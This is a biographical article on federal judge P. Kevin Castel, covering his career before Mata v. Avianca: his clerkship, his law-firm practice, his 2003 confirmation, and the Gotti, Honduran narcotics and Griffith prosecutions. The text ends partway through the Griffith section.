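# Judge P. Kevin Castel's career before Mata v. Avianca

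## Who is P. Kevin Castel, and what did he do before he became a judge?

P. Kevin Castel is a federal trial judge in Manhattan. His court, the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York (S.D.N.Y.), covers Manhattan, the Bronx and six counties to the north. He spent two years there as a law clerk and worked for 26 years at the New York law firm Cahill Gordon & Reindel before joining the court as a judge in 2003. In 2017 he took senior status, a form of semi-retirement that lets a judge keep hearing cases while the seat opens for a successor.

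Most people who know Castel's name know it from *Mata v. Avianca*. Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York, and the suit reached the Southern District of New York in 2022. Avianca asked Castel to dismiss the suit because it was filed too late. In March 2023 Mata's lawyers answered with a brief that cited court decisions invented by ChatGPT, which one of the lawyers had used for research. When Castel ordered copies of the decisions, the lawyers filed texts that also came from ChatGPT. In June 2023 Castel dismissed the suit, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000, and ordered them to write to Mata and to the real judges whose names appeared on the invented opinions.

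### The court and the office

A district judge is a federal trial judge. The President nominates district judges, the Senate confirms them, and they hold office for life. They usually sit alone. In a civil case, the judge rules on the lawyers' motions, supervises the exchange of evidence and presides over any trial. In a criminal case, the judge decides what evidence the jury may hear, explains the law to the jurors and, after a conviction, sets the sentence. The losing side can appeal to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that reviews S.D.N.Y. decisions.

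Federal trial courts hear federal crimes, suits under federal statutes and treaties, and larger disputes between citizens of different states. Mata's suit over his knee injury was a federal matter because a treaty governs injuries on international flights. The federal court in Manhattan hears an odd mixture of cases. *Hon. Kevin Thomas Duffy*, Ainsworth's 2016 profile of the judge for whom he and Castel both clerked, describes some of Duffy's: the prosecution of the World Trade Center bombers, an Israeli request to extradite a Hamas leader, and a dispute over whether President Carter could cancel court orders against Iranian assets to free the American hostages. Disney also won a preliminary injunction there to stop a film called *The Life and Times of the Happy Hooker* from using the "Mickey Mouse March".

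The caseload is also large. Duffy recalled in a 2012 speech, which Ainsworth reprinted, that the court gave him 636 cases when he arrived. At the hearing printed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Confirmation Hearings on Federal Appointments* (2004), Castel called the work of the New York federal courts "a crushing load." A judge with that many cases cannot research each one from scratch and relies heavily on the lawyers to describe the law accurately.

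### St. John's and the clerkship

Castel was born in Jamaica, Queens, in 1950, according to *Castel, P. Kevin*, his entry in the Federal Judicial Center's directory of federal judges. He earned a B.S. from St. John's University in 1972 and a J.D. from its law school in 1975. Senator Charles Schumer of New York listed the same degrees when he introduced Castel to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2003, and added that St. John's is also in Queens. The public record contains little else about his student years.

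Immediately after law school, Castel clerked for Judge Kevin Thomas Duffy of the Southern District of New York from 1975 to 1977. A law clerk is a lawyer, often a recent graduate, who spends a year or two researching and drafting for a judge and observing the judge's courtroom.

Duffy grew up in a poor Irish immigrant family in the Bronx and went to Fordham's law school at night while working by day for a Second Circuit judge. He then prosecuted federal crimes in Manhattan and ran the New York office of the Securities and Exchange Commission. President Nixon appointed him to the bench in 1972, and Ainsworth writes that he was then the youngest member of the federal judiciary. In his first year he was assigned *United States v. Tramunti*, a narcotics case against the boss of the Lucchese crime family and about thirty others. The sentence "John Spurdis is a liar," about a law enforcement witness,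 is the entire first paragraph of one of his opinions in the case.

Much of what Castel has said about those years comes from two tributes. Castel (2021), in *Kevin Thomas Duffy*, an essay for the online edition of the Fordham Law Review, described Duffy's methods at trial. Castel (2023), in *Remarks at the Memorial Mass for Kevin and Irene Duffy*, dealt more with Duffy himself. Both are the work of a devoted friend and should be read as such. Most of the famous trials in the essay took place after Castel had left Duffy's chambers, and he reconstructs them largely from published opinions. That makes his accounts easier to check, and the Second Circuit did uphold Duffy in most of those cases.

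Castel saw one episode himself, during *United States v. Taylor*, a long trial with several defendants. Duffy could not rule out that jurors had seen some of the defendants in handcuffs. None of the lawyers wanted him to question the jurors, since that might only draw attention to the problem. So he told the jury, without naming anyone, that some defendants were in custody because, unlike the others, they could not afford bail, and that jurors must draw no conclusion from this. The Second Circuit approved of the instruction in 1977.

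Castel admired this sort of practical fix, and his essay describes several more. To choose jurors for the first World Trade Center trial, Duffy questioned 150 people in groups of fifty about hardship and what they already knew. Sixty remained, and he questioned them in groups of twelve about bias, then questioned those still left one at a time. The lawyers did not have to use their challenges until he had finished. Duffy disliked written questionnaires, which he thought led to squabbles and made the judge lose control of the process. Castel reported that he had used one in only one case.

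In December 1985 gunmen killed Paul Castellano, the reputed head of the Gambino crime family, outside a Manhattan steakhouse. He and nine other defendants were two and a half months into a trial before Judge Duffy, and the other nine promptly asked for a mistrial. Duffy questioned every juror separately the next day, and again three weeks later for a whole day. All of them knew of the murder but none had heard anything about the other nine defendants, and he went on with the trial. Duffy later dismissed the charges against one of the nine, and the jury acquitted two and convicted six. Castel took the acquittals as good evidence that the jurors had followed the judge's instructions.

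Duffy also promised juries that no lawyer would use a word longer than "delicatessen." To explain circumstantial evidence, he told them about Robinson Crusoe finding size 13 footprints on his beach, and then about a school bully who steps on another child's toe and says it was an accident. The Second Circuit thought the first story entirely proper but objected to the second because it assumed the boy's guilt from the start. The court nonetheless let the verdict stand. Castel, who admired Duffy, defended the attempt, saying that innovators do not always succeed the first time. But in a footnote he pointed out another flaw, which the appeals court had not mentioned. The other children "knew" the boy was lying because of his reputation, and a jury is not supposed to reason that way.

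Duffy could be rough with lawyers. In his 2023 remarks, Castel recalled him telling unprepared lawyers that a judge is only as good as the lawyers in front of him, "and today I stink." Duffy called some lawyers "Elevenments," his carpenter father's word for men who could not quite measure twelve inches. He told others to bring a toothbrush if they tried something again, meaning that they might spend the night in jail for contempt. Apparently to provoke a mistrial, one lawyer who had not been admitted to practice in the court defied Duffy's rule that everyone stay seated while the jury walked out. Duffy held him in contempt and later withdrew the finding as a waste of time.

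The two tributes differ somewhat on Duffy's temper, though presumably both are accurate. In the essay, Duffy lowers his voice to a whisper when displeased, so the whole room has to strain to hear him. At the Mass, Castel read out a written request from Duffy that someone publicly apologize to anyone Duffy had yelled at without cause. Castel declined, saying that if Duffy yelled at you, you probably deserved it.

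When Duffy wanted to be merciful and had no legal authority for it, he would cite *In re Rachmones*, a case that did not exist. *Rachmones* is Yiddish for compassion. The citation was a joke, and Duffy presumably expected the lawyers to get it. Castel told the story at the Mass on April 1, 2023, a month after Mata's lawyers had filed their brief.

In the essay, Castel recalls that during his clerkship in the 1970s, neither judges nor clerks had computer databases of decisions. Clerks looked for precedents with the West Key Number system, a printed index that sorts points of law under numbered headings. Castel wrote that finding an answer to a specific question of case management that way was "close to impossible." He was explaining why Duffy had relied so much on instinct, but he seems to have thought the habit sound anyway. He believed that most problems in managing a trial call for one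 part case law and two parts intuition and experience.

It is harder to say how much of this Castel carried into his own courtroom. Duffy's portrait hangs there, and Castel wrote that in tough spots he asks himself, "What would KTD do?" But he also wrote that nobody should try to copy Duffy's style. When Schumer asked him at the 2003 hearing to name a judge he admired, he first named Michael Mukasey, then chief judge of the S.D.N.Y., for his temperament and courage. He then added Duffy, "my own personal mentor," who was still sitting on the court.

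### Cahill Gordon & Reindel

Castel joined Cahill Gordon in 1977 as an associate, a salaried lawyer who works under the firm's partners. He became a partner, one of the firm's owners, in 1983 and stayed until he became a judge. Schumer told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Castel had also been the firm's administrative partner for several years. At most firms, that partner manages staff, budgets and offices alongside his own cases, but Schumer did not describe the role at Cahill.

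The best short description of his practice is Senator Orrin Hatch's, in the Congressional Record (2003). Hatch, the Utah Republican who chaired the committee, said that Castel had spent much of his career on complex commercial litigation, "including securities, antitrust, intellectual property, employment and products liability cases." (Hatch also credited him with 20 years of legal experience. That is about right for his time as a partner, but he had left law school 28 years before.)

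Commercial litigation means business lawsuits, usually over money and involving at least one company. A partner takes on the client, advises whether to fight or settle, and directs the associates who do much of the research and drafting. The lawyer who signs a brief is responsible to the court for it, even if someone else did the research. If the client is the defendant, the team often begins with a motion to dismiss, which argues that the plaintiff would lose even if every fact in the complaint were true. If that fails, the case moves to discovery, in which each side demands the other's documents and questions its witnesses under oath. This can take years. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on the ground that the evidence leaves a jury nothing to decide. Most cases settle, so a litigation partner can go a long time between trials and still produce a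 great many briefs.

The fields on Hatch's list differ mainly in who is suing and why. In securities cases, investors typically say that a company or its bankers misled them about what they were buying. Antitrust plaintiffs accuse companies of fixing prices or shutting out competitors. Intellectual property cases concern patents, copyrights and trademarks, while employment cases range from discrimination claims to disputes over an executive's contract. Products liability cases concern injuries from defective goods, and they are the only cases on the list in which the plaintiff is often a physically injured individual, as the plaintiff in *Mata* was.

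The list includes no criminal work. Stephen Robinson, who appeared at the same hearing for a seat on the same court, had been a federal prosecutor, but neither senator's account mentions such experience for Castel. His two years with Duffy may well have been his closest exposure to criminal trials before he presided over them.

In their remarks on Castel's 26 years of practice, Hatch and Schumer mentioned five fields of law and a couple of job titles, but no clients, cases or results. Those details are most likely to be in the questionnaire Castel filled in for the committee, which asks nominees to describe the most significant cases they have litigated. His starts at page 50 of the printed volume of hearings, but the text version on the Congress website has only image placeholders there.

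### Bar associations and the Legal Aid Society

Outside the firm, Castel was president of the Federal Bar Council, an association of lawyers who practice in federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The post would have brought him into regular contact with the judges he later joined. According to Hatch's statement in the Congressional Record, Castel wrote extensively on corporate litigation in that role, though Hatch cited no titles. Hatch also credited him with leadership positions in the New York State Bar Association and the Legal Aid Society, which provides free lawyers to people in New York City who cannot afford one. Schumer said Castel had served on Legal Aid's board of directors.

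In *Statement of Senator Patrick Leahy*, Leahy (2003), the committee's senior Democrat, went somewhat further, saying that Castel, Robinson and a third nominee, Richard Holwell, all had "commendable records of providing legal services to disadvantaged persons." Hatch gave details only for Holwell, citing a ten-year suit on behalf of Black employees of the Long Island Rail Road. For Castel, the public statements show a seat on the board, which involves oversight and probably fundraising. He may also have represented poor clients himself, but neither Leahy nor his colleagues described a case in which he did.

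## How did Castel reach the federal bench in 2003?

President George W. Bush nominated Castel on March 5, 2003, and the Senate confirmed him on September 17. The public record shows no sign that any senator opposed him. Democrats and Republicans fought over Bush's judicial nominees for much of that year, but mostly over those for the appeals courts, and a deal on New York's vacancies kept Castel further out of the dispute.

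### The nomination and the bar association's rating

A nomination goes first to the Senate Judiciary Committee, which may hold a hearing and then vote on whether to send it to the full Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Circuit and District Court Nominations* explains that a nomination can fail at any of these points simply because the next step never happens.

*Nominations Submitted to the Senate* (2003), the official list in the Public Papers of the Presidents, shows that Bush nominated Castel to replace Lawrence McKenna, who had retired. Bush nominated Stephen Robinson the same day. He had nominated Richard Holwell on January 7, along with Sandra Feuerstein, a state appellate judge chosen for the Eastern District of New York, the federal court for Brooklyn, Queens, Staten Island and Long Island. The four nominations then moved through the Senate together.

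A committee of the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national lawyers' organization, unanimously rated Castel "well qualified," its highest grade, according to Ballotpedia's *Kevin Castel*. Earlier presidents had let the ABA vet candidates before choosing them. Bush ended that practice, but the ABA kept rating nominees, as the Federalist Society's *The ABA Standing Committee on Federal Judiciary* recounts. By 2003 the ABA was therefore advising the Senate on a choice the President had already made.

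The rating suggests that other lawyers thought well of Castel, but it did not guarantee an easy confirmation. Miguel Estrada and Priscilla Owen, the two nominees Democrats were blocking that spring, had the same unanimous rating.

### The fights over other nominees

Bush had nominated Estrada and Owen to federal appeals courts in 2001. In 2003, the Democratic minority blocked both with filibusters, which kept debate open so that the Senate never voted. Ending a filibuster took the votes of 60 of the 100 senators.

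White House Counsel Alberto Gonzales gave the Republican account in a May 6 letter to Schumer (White House, 2003). He wrote that no filibuster had ever before denied an appeals court nominee a vote, and that most senators supported both nominees. He quoted several pages of Democrats' past demands for prompt votes, including Schumer's complaint in 2000 that delay "makes a mockery of the Constitution." He conceded that the problem predated Bush's presidency and that too many of President Clinton's appeals court nominees had also never received a vote.

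Democrats put far more weight on that history. In the Congressional Record, one Democratic senator said that Republicans had stopped more than 50 of Clinton's nominees, usually by never giving them a hearing. Leahy pointed out that the committee's July 22 hearing on judges was its 14th of 2003, more than Hatch, the chairman, had allowed in any full year under Clinton. Democrats also accused Bush of choosing judges who would undermine environmental protections, abortion rights and civil rights, according to the summary of the Los Angeles Times' *White House and Senate Compromise on Most Judicial Nominations*.

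Another complaint concerned the blue slip, a form on which a nominee's home-state senators tell the committee whether they approve. Salon (2001) reported that Democrats had resolved to keep the policy under Bush so they would have the same say over judges from their states that Republicans had under Clinton. On July 30, 2003, eight days after Castel's hearing, Hatch held a hearing for a Michigan nominee whom both of the state's senators opposed. Leahy said the committee had never done that before.

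Schumer liked to answer the charge of obstruction by saying, "we have confirmed 150; we have blocked two." The Senate had confirmed only 138 when he said it in July, and the total didn't pass 150 until the day it confirmed Castel. Schumer's total also included many district judges whom nobody opposed, while Gonzales was complaining about the appeals courts. Republicans had been able to stop Clinton's nominees quietly because they controlled the committee, but Democrats in 2003 had to block nominees on the Senate floor, where everyone could see.

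### The New York agreement

Schumer first sought a nationwide deal rather than one limited to New York. On April 30 he proposed citizen commissions in every state, with the President and the opposing party's leader in the Senate each picking half the members. A commission would choose one person for each vacancy, and the President would have to nominate that person. Gonzales refused in a letter of May 6, citing Alexander Hamilton's view that party negotiations over appointments would rarely put the public service first.

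By July Gonzales had nonetheless negotiated an agreement with Schumer and George Pataki, New York's Republican governor, covering all of the state's current and expected vacancies. The President still made the nominations, which he could not really have done under the commissions. Schumer's office later described the terms in *Schumer Formally Asks President To Nominate Former Staten Island District Attorney Murphy*. Schumer and Pataki would back every New York nominee already before the Senate or still undergoing background checks. In return, the White House and Pataki would back Schumer's choice, Paul Crotty, for the next S.D.N.Y. vacancy, and Schumer would also choose the next nominee for the Eastern District.

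Under that arrangement, Castel was one of the White House's nominees, whom Schumer accepted in exchange for later picks of his own. Schumer told the hearing that he was proud to have "played a role" in putting all four New Yorkers on the court, which may mean only that he had let their nominations proceed. Neither he nor the White House said publicly who had first suggested Castel.

Schumer had less leverage than before, but he could still return a negative blue slip or join a filibuster. In a January New York Post report, *Spitzer-Blitzed Pol Dora Irizarry Eyed As Fed Judge*, Seifman and Orin (2003) wrote that the White House had deferred to him on New York appointments while Democrats controlled the Senate, and that he lost clout when Republicans took over. The White House got a batch of judges confirmed without trouble.

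The timing suggests that the deal helped move Castel's nomination forward. He waited 139 days for a hearing. The committee approved him nine days later, and the full Senate confirmed him 48 days after that, a period that included the August recess. Schumer said that he, Pataki and Gonzales had put the "finishing touches" on the deal in the several weeks before the hearing. He did not say he had been holding the nominations back until then, and the delay may only have meant that the committee was busy.

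At the hearing, Schumer compared the agreement to a baseball trade in which everyone wins, with "a fifth judge to be named later." He said he judged nominees on legal excellence, moderation and diversity. By moderation he meant avoiding either political extreme, because he thought ideologues tend to make law instead of interpreting it. He argued that the four nominees were moderate because it would be hard to find even one remark by any of them that sounded like an ideologue's. That test is fairly easy for a commercial litigator to pass, since a litigator's public writing is mostly about clients' disputes. Schumer applied the diversity test to the nominees as a group, acknowledging that no individual could be diverse.

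The cooperation continued for some time. In June 2004, the Senate confirmed Bush's ninth judge in New York, leaving one vacancy in the state, according to the Congressional Record. Crotty's nomination reached the Senate floor in April 2005. Leahy noted in the Congressional Record (2005) that Crotty, the Democrat's pick, had strong Republican ties, and blamed the Republican leadership for his five-month wait.

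### The hearing on July 22

The Senate Judiciary Committee added the New Yorkers to its July 22 hearing less than a week beforehand and waived its usual waiting period after a nominee's paperwork is complete. The transcript lists three of the nineteen members as present: Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, who presided; Charles Grassley, who had come to introduce an appeals court nominee from Iowa, his home state; and Schumer, who left partway through. The hearing covered seven nominees in 66 minutes.

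Castel sat on a panel with five other district court nominees and made no opening statement. The senators asked the whole panel three questions, and he had to answer first each time.

Schumer asked the nominees to name a judge they admired. Before naming Mukasey and Duffy, Castel joked that people might accuse him of trying to influence a future colleague. He praised Mukasey's character and Duffy's influence on him, but did not mention either judge's opinions or legal theories. Brent McKnight, a nominee from North Carolina, picked the appeals judge Learned Hand, partly for his precise analysis and language.

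Sessions asked how the nominees understood the role of the courts. He said that federal judges serve for life and that one who misreads the Constitution is difficult to deal with. Castel answered that respect for the rule of law means "a tremendous respect for the separation of powers," which he said he believed in "down to my toes." He added that Congress, the President and the courts each had to keep to their own domain. He said he would not "play amateur legislator" and would follow the precedents of the Supreme Court and the court of appeals.

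Castel gave the answer Sessions hoped for. Feuerstein and Holwell said they agreed with him, and the other three said much the same. The answer also roughly describes a district judge's job, since the Second Circuit can reverse a judge who ignores its decisions. Sessions did not ask what the nominees would do when precedent is unclear or conflicting, which judges differ over more.

His last question was whether the nominees would put in extraordinary hours and manage their dockets effectively. Castel replied that nobody gets to that table without "an incredible work ethic." His family had asked whether he would work harder as a judge than he did as a law firm partner, and he had told them he probably would, for at least the first three years, "until I get my sea legs." The other nominees promised hard work in general terms, while Castel gave a specific forecast, which was sensible for a business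 litigator about to start presiding over criminal trials.

No senator asked Castel about a case, a client or anything he had written. The printed volume contains two other nominees' written answers to follow-up questions from that day, but none from him. The committee could be much more thorough when it had doubts. For Dora Irizarry, a New York nominee who appeared that October, it took testimony from ABA officials, New York judges and a former bar association president.

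Sessions told the panel that the bar association, the President, the FBI and the Senate's staff had all investigated them. Those inquiries probably examined Castel more closely than the hearing did, but they were largely private. The hearing is decent evidence that he had no enemies on the committee and held a conventional view of a judge's job, or at least knew how to express one. It shows almost nothing about how he would sentence a defendant or handle a lawyer who misled him. Senators could examine about 15 years of Feuerstein's judicial work, but they had to go by Castel's reputation because he had never been a judge.

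### The committee and the Senate vote

On July 31 the committee sent Castel's nomination to the full Senate. Leahy used the occasion to accuse Republicans of double standards and of abandoning a rule that protected the minority. He praised New York as a model for the rest of the country. Some of the state's four nominees might be Republican or conservative, he said, "but we do not object," because they were qualified consensus candidates. The Senate confirmed McKnight that day and left the New York nominees until after the summer recess.

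The Senate took up Castel and the three other New York nominees on the afternoon of September 17. The Congressional Record (2003) shows five consecutive votes on judges, with ten minutes for each vote and two minutes of debate beforehand. David Proctor of Alabama was confirmed first, 92 to 0. Schumer then spoke once for all four New Yorkers.

These were roll calls, in which a clerk calls each senator's name and records the answer. The Senate had not always held them for uncontroversial judges, and Hatch had complained in July that they took up a lot of the Senate's time. Democrats may have liked having unanimous votes to point to when Republicans accused them of obstruction.

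That afternoon the weather was bad and some senators had planes to catch. Members of both parties asked Leahy whether the last three judges could go through by voice vote. He was willing if there were no roll calls on other business that day. Rick Santorum, speaking for the Republicans, could not yet promise that, and Leahy replied that "we might as well go ahead." The Senate confirmed Feuerstein, also by 92 to 0. Bill Frist, the majority leader, then announced that there would be no more roll calls until Monday, and Leahy dropped his request for roll calls on the other three.

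In a voice vote, senators call out yes or no together and the presiding officer declares the result, so there is no count or list of names. According to the Congressional Record, the presiding officer next put the question on Holwell and then on Robinson, heard no objection, and declared each confirmed. Castel came last. The Record prints a speech by Hatch in his favor but lists Hatch as absent from both roll calls that afternoon, so Hatch presumably submitted the text in writing.

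Castel would almost certainly have won a roll call by about the same margin as Feuerstein, but the vote would have added little to what we know about him. Few of the 92 senators can have known much about a trial lawyer from New York. They relied on the committee and on the two home-state senators, Schumer and Hillary Clinton, who both supported him.

Castel's confirmation took 196 days. He had no apparent opponents, but the Senate still took 16 days longer than the 180-day limit Bush had proposed for a vote on every nominee. Estrada had withdrawn on September 4, more than two years after his nomination, according to a Justice Department table.

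A judge's appointment is complete only when the President signs a commission after the Senate consents. Castel received his commission on September 22.

### Senior status and a successor

Castel took senior status on August 5, 2017, according to the Federal Judicial Center. Federal judges can do so at 65 or older, once their age and years of service add up to at least 80. Schumer said at the 2003 hearing that Castel would turn 53 in two weeks, so Castel turned 67 on or about the day he took senior status. He had almost 14 years of service by then, which was more than the 13 he needed at 67 but just short of the 14 he would have needed at 66. He therefore seems to have taken senior status on the first day he could.

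President Trump nominated Philip Halpern to Castel's former seat in November 2018, but the Senate did not vote on him. Halpern had been a law clerk in the S.D.N.Y. in the early 1980s and had practiced in White Plains since 1984. Trump nominated him again on January 23, 2019, and the Senate confirmed him on February 12, 2020, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Halpern, Philip Morgan*. He received his commission nine days later, two and a half years after Castel gave up the seat.

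## Which major criminal cases did he preside over?

By 2022 Castel had presided over the fourth racketeering trial of John A. Gotti, the trials of two Hondurans accused of shipping cocaine with official protection, and the prosecution of an American software developer who gave a talk in North Korea. Juries convicted both Hondurans but not Gotti. The developer pleaded guilty, and Castel sentenced him and the two Hondurans.

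### United States v. John A. Gotti

Gotti, known as "Junior," is a son of the John Gotti who took over the Gambino crime family after the murder of Paul Castellano. The younger Gotti pleaded guilty to racketeering in 1999 and said he had left the Mafia at about that time. Prosecutors in Manhattan did not believe him. They tried him three times in 2005 and 2006, accusing him of ordering the kidnapping of Curtis Sliwa, a radio host who had criticized his father, but all three juries deadlocked. The deadlocks left prosecutors free to try him again, but in October 2006 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced in *Statement on the Retrial of John A. Gotti* (2006) that it would not.

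In July 2008, federal prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, charged Gotti with racketeering conspiracy, an agreement to run an organization through a pattern of crimes. The alleged pattern now included three murders, all in New York. Gotti asked the Tampa court to transfer the case to New York. Judge Merryday (2008) granted the request, finding that prosecutors had charged the same conspiracy that three New York juries had already considered. He wrote that their choice of Florida created the "unmistakable and disquieting impression" of forum shopping, or looking for a court where one is more likely to win.

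Castel got the case, although another Manhattan judge, Shira Scheindlin, had presided over the first three trials. Gotti asked him to pass it to her because she knew the background. In January 2009 Castel refused, and he also refused bail, according to *Judge refuses Gotti bail request* (2009), a blog's summary of a New York Daily News story. Prosecutors had argued that Gotti was a risk to the public, Fox News reported. In April Castel declined to spend public money on Seth Ginsberg, who had defended Gotti at the earlier trials, and two paralegals. He offered a public defender instead, according to *No public cash for Gotti defense lawyer* (2009), another summary from the same blog. (A defendant who cannot afford a lawyer has a right to one, but not to the lawyer of his choice.)

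Castel also refused to dismiss the indictment and denied another bail request, which Gotti's lawyers based on his kidney stones and what they considered poor medical care in jail. Ballotpedia does not give Castel's reasons. It dates the ruling to July 8, 2009, but cites a newspaper article from May 1, so one of the dates is presumably wrong.

On August 3 prosecutors added two murder charges, accusing Gotti of having the drug dealers George Grosso and Bruce Gotterup killed in 1988 and 1991. A HuffPost column explained that racketeering conspiracy can only be prosecuted within a time limit, so jurors who believed that Gotti had quit the Mafia in 1999 might have to acquit him. Murder connected with a large drug conspiracy has no time limit because it can carry the death penalty, even though the Justice Department had already decided not to seek death for Gotti. Jurors could therefore believe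 he had quit and still convict him of the murders.

Both men had died in Queens, outside the Southern District, and Gotti argued that a Manhattan court could not try those charges. One federal statute treats a murder as committed where the killer inflicted the injury. Prosecutors conceded that they would lose if that statute applied. Another statute allows a crime that spans several districts to be tried in any one of them.

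In an opinion of September 17, Castel sided with the prosecutors. He reasoned that the charge had two elements, a killing and a drug conspiracy. A drug conspiracy continues over time and in many places, and prosecutors promised to prove that cocaine and drug money had passed through the Southern District. He contrasted this with the murder of a foreign official, a federal crime that happens at a single moment and would have to be tried where it happened.

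Another judge of his court had reached the same result in 2007, but Castel noted that prosecutors in her case had also charged the drug conspiracy separately. He quoted a Second Circuit warning against stretching the idea of a continuing crime too far, and he required prosecutors to prove at trial that part of the conspiracy took place in his district. If he had ruled the other way, the government would have lost its fallback charges in Manhattan. The Second Circuit did not review the ruling after trial because the jury did not convict Gotti of anything.

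The government's main witness was John Alite, a former friend of Gotti's and an admitted mob enforcer. He testified that Gotti had repeatedly pressed him to kill a childhood friend who was telling people he sold drugs for Gotti. The defense argued that Alite and other former criminals were lying to shorten their own sentences. CBS News' *4th Mistrial Declared for "Junior" Gotti* describes two outbursts while the jury was out of the room, one by Gotti at Alite and one by Gotti's mother, who screamed that prosecutors were railroading her son.

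After 11 days of deliberation, the jurors wrote to Castel that they could not agree on any count, and he declared a mistrial on December 1, 2009. Some jurors said afterward that they had been evenly split on every charge throughout, but one said they all agreed that Alite was the least credible witness.

Castel then released Gotti, who had been in jail for more than a year, on a $2 million bond while prosecutors decided what to do. Gotti had been tried four times without a conviction, which presumably made further detention harder to justify. On January 13, 2010, the U.S. Attorney, Preet Bharara, dropped the case. According to his office's *Statement on U.S. v. John A. Gotti* (2010), Castel approved the order ending it. Prosecutors need a judge's permission to drop an indictment, but judges rarely refuse. Ginsberg told CBS News that he hoped the government would "stick to it this time."

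### The Honduran cocaine cases

Juan Antonio "Tony" Hernández was a Honduran congressman whose brother, Juan Orlando Hernández, was the country's president from 2014 to 2022. Federal agents arrested Tony Hernández at Miami's airport in 2018, and prosecutors in Manhattan charged him with conspiring to import cocaine, two machine-gun offenses and lying to law enforcement.

Before the trial, Castel had to decide whether jurors could hear an interview Hernández had given to drug agents, without a lawyer, on the day of his arrest. In it he denied trafficking but admitted that he knew several traffickers and that they had offered to work with him. According to the Second Circuit's *United States v. Hernandez* (2024), Hernández told the agents he wanted to cooperate but would like to first call Manuel Retureta, a lawyer he had not spoken to in over a year. The agents could not reach Retureta, and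 prosecutors told them not to go ahead. When the agents said they would take him to jail without an interview, Hernández replied that he wanted to talk right then. They tried Retureta again without success and asked Hernández whether he had a lawyer. He said he did not know. The prosecutors then approved the interview, and he signed a form waiving his right to have a lawyer present.

Hernández argued that the prosecutors had violated his constitutional right to counsel and broken an ethics rule that bars lawyers from contacting someone they know has a lawyer in the matter. Castel found that the prosecutors did not actually know he had a lawyer, and that Hernández had restarted the conversation. The appeals court agreed on both points and added that the prosecutors could hardly have known better than Hernández whether Retureta still represented him.

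During the trial, an alternate juror wrote to Castel that traffickers had "the means, money, and motive to try something nefarious" against the jury. The juror said that this did not affect his impartiality and that he had not discussed it with the other jurors. A day later, he added that a stranger had photographed him and at least one other juror at close range outside the courthouse. Castel dismissed him with both sides' agreement. The defense wanted Castel to investigate further, but he was reluctant to begin an inquiry that "plants the seeds of concern where they may not exist."

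Duffy had questioned every juror after Castellano's murder, but that killing was big news and his jurors all knew about it. Castel had one worried alternate, who said he had kept his worries to himself. The Second Circuit remarked that questioning the man privately before dismissing him might have provided extra assurance without alarming anyone else. But it reasoned that "sometimes less is more" on such questions and held that Castel had acted within his discretion.

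The jury convicted Hernández on all four counts on October 18, 2019. On March 30, 2021, Castel sentenced him to life in prison and ordered him to forfeit $138.5 million. PRI (2021) reported that the charges carried a minimum of 40 years. Hernández was 42 and had been in custody since 2018, so the minimum would have kept him in prison until he was about 80, or earlier with time off for good behavior.

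Castel called Hernández's life sentence "richly deserved," according to VOA (2021). Univision reported that Hernández's privileged family, legal training and time in Congress influenced Castel, who said that Hernández "could have used his considerable talents for good." The judge also calculated that the 185,000 kilograms of cocaine in the case amounted to 1.5 billion doses of about an eighth of a gram each.

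Geovanny Fuentes Ramírez went on trial before Castel in March 2021. Prosecutors said he had run a cocaine laboratory in northern Honduras, using police and soldiers as guards, and had tortured and shot an officer he blamed for a raid on it. After two weeks, a jury convicted him of drug and weapons offenses, eight days before Castel sentenced Tony Hernández. Castel sentenced Fuentes Ramírez to life in prison on February 8, 2022, and ordered him to forfeit $151.7 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Honduran National Geovanny Fuentes Ramirez Sentenced To Life In Prison*. Like Tony Hernández, he also received a mandatory 30 years for the machine guns in addition to the life term. Before hearing the sentence, Fuentes Ramírez wept, insisted he was innocent and accused prosecutors of fabricating the evidence, Radio América reported.

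On appeal, Fuentes Ramírez argued that his 2020 indictment came after the five-year time limit because prosecutors had not proved that he did anything for the conspiracy after 2015. The Second Circuit rejected this argument on the same principle Castel had relied on in Gotti's case, that a conspiracy is a continuing crime. The time limit does not start to run until the conspiracy ends, and Fuentes Ramírez's falling-out with one partner did not end it. The court also rejected his claim that a life sentence was unreasonable, and it upheld both men's convictions in January 2024.

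The two trials made public much evidence about President Juan Orlando Hernández, though neither jury had to decide whether he was guilty. In *Former Honduran Congressman Tony Hernández Sentenced To Life In Prison*, the U.S. Attorney's Office said that Tony Hernández accepted $1 million for his brother's 2013 campaign from the Mexican cartel leader Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán and promised to protect cocaine shipments in return. At the second trial, a witness said that the president and Fuentes Ramírez had plotted to "shove the drugs right up the noses of the gringos," according to Univision's *Alleged drug trafficking "partner" of former Honduran president sentenced to life in* (2022). Kinosian reported that prosecutors named the president as a co-conspirator without charging him, and that he denied the accusations.

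Honduras extradited its former president, Juan Orlando Hernández, to New York in 2022. Prosecutors had charged him under the same docket number as his brother and Fuentes Ramírez, so his case also went to Castel and was pending when Castel received Mata's suit. According to Courthouse News' *Ex-Honduran president gets 45 years in prison for narco-bribery conspiracy*, a jury convicted Hernández on all counts in March 2024, and Castel sentenced him that June to 45 years, although prosecutors had wanted life plus 30 years. President Trump pardoned him and he left prison in December 2025, according to the Associated Press' *Honduran judge dismisses fraud and money laundering case against former President Hernández* (2026). In April 2026 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2026) threw out the judgment because of the pardon, without finding fault with the trial.

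### United States v. Virgil Griffith

Virgil Griffith had worked as a scientist at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. In April 2019 he spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in Pyongyang, North Korea, although the U.S. government had told him not to go. The authorities arrested him that November.

Prosecutors charged Virgil Griffith with conspiring to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President restrict dealings with foreign countries in a declared emergency. Under that law and an executive order, Americans need a Treasury Department license to export goods, services or technology to North Korea, as Willkie's *US citizen sentenced to more than 5 years in prison* (2022) explains. Prosecutors said his services included advice on using cryptocurrency to evade sanctions. Blockworks' *Virgil Griffith Sentenced to 5 Years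 in Prison in N. Korean Sanctions* notes that his presentation used publicly available information about open-source software, but the ban covers services as well as secret information.

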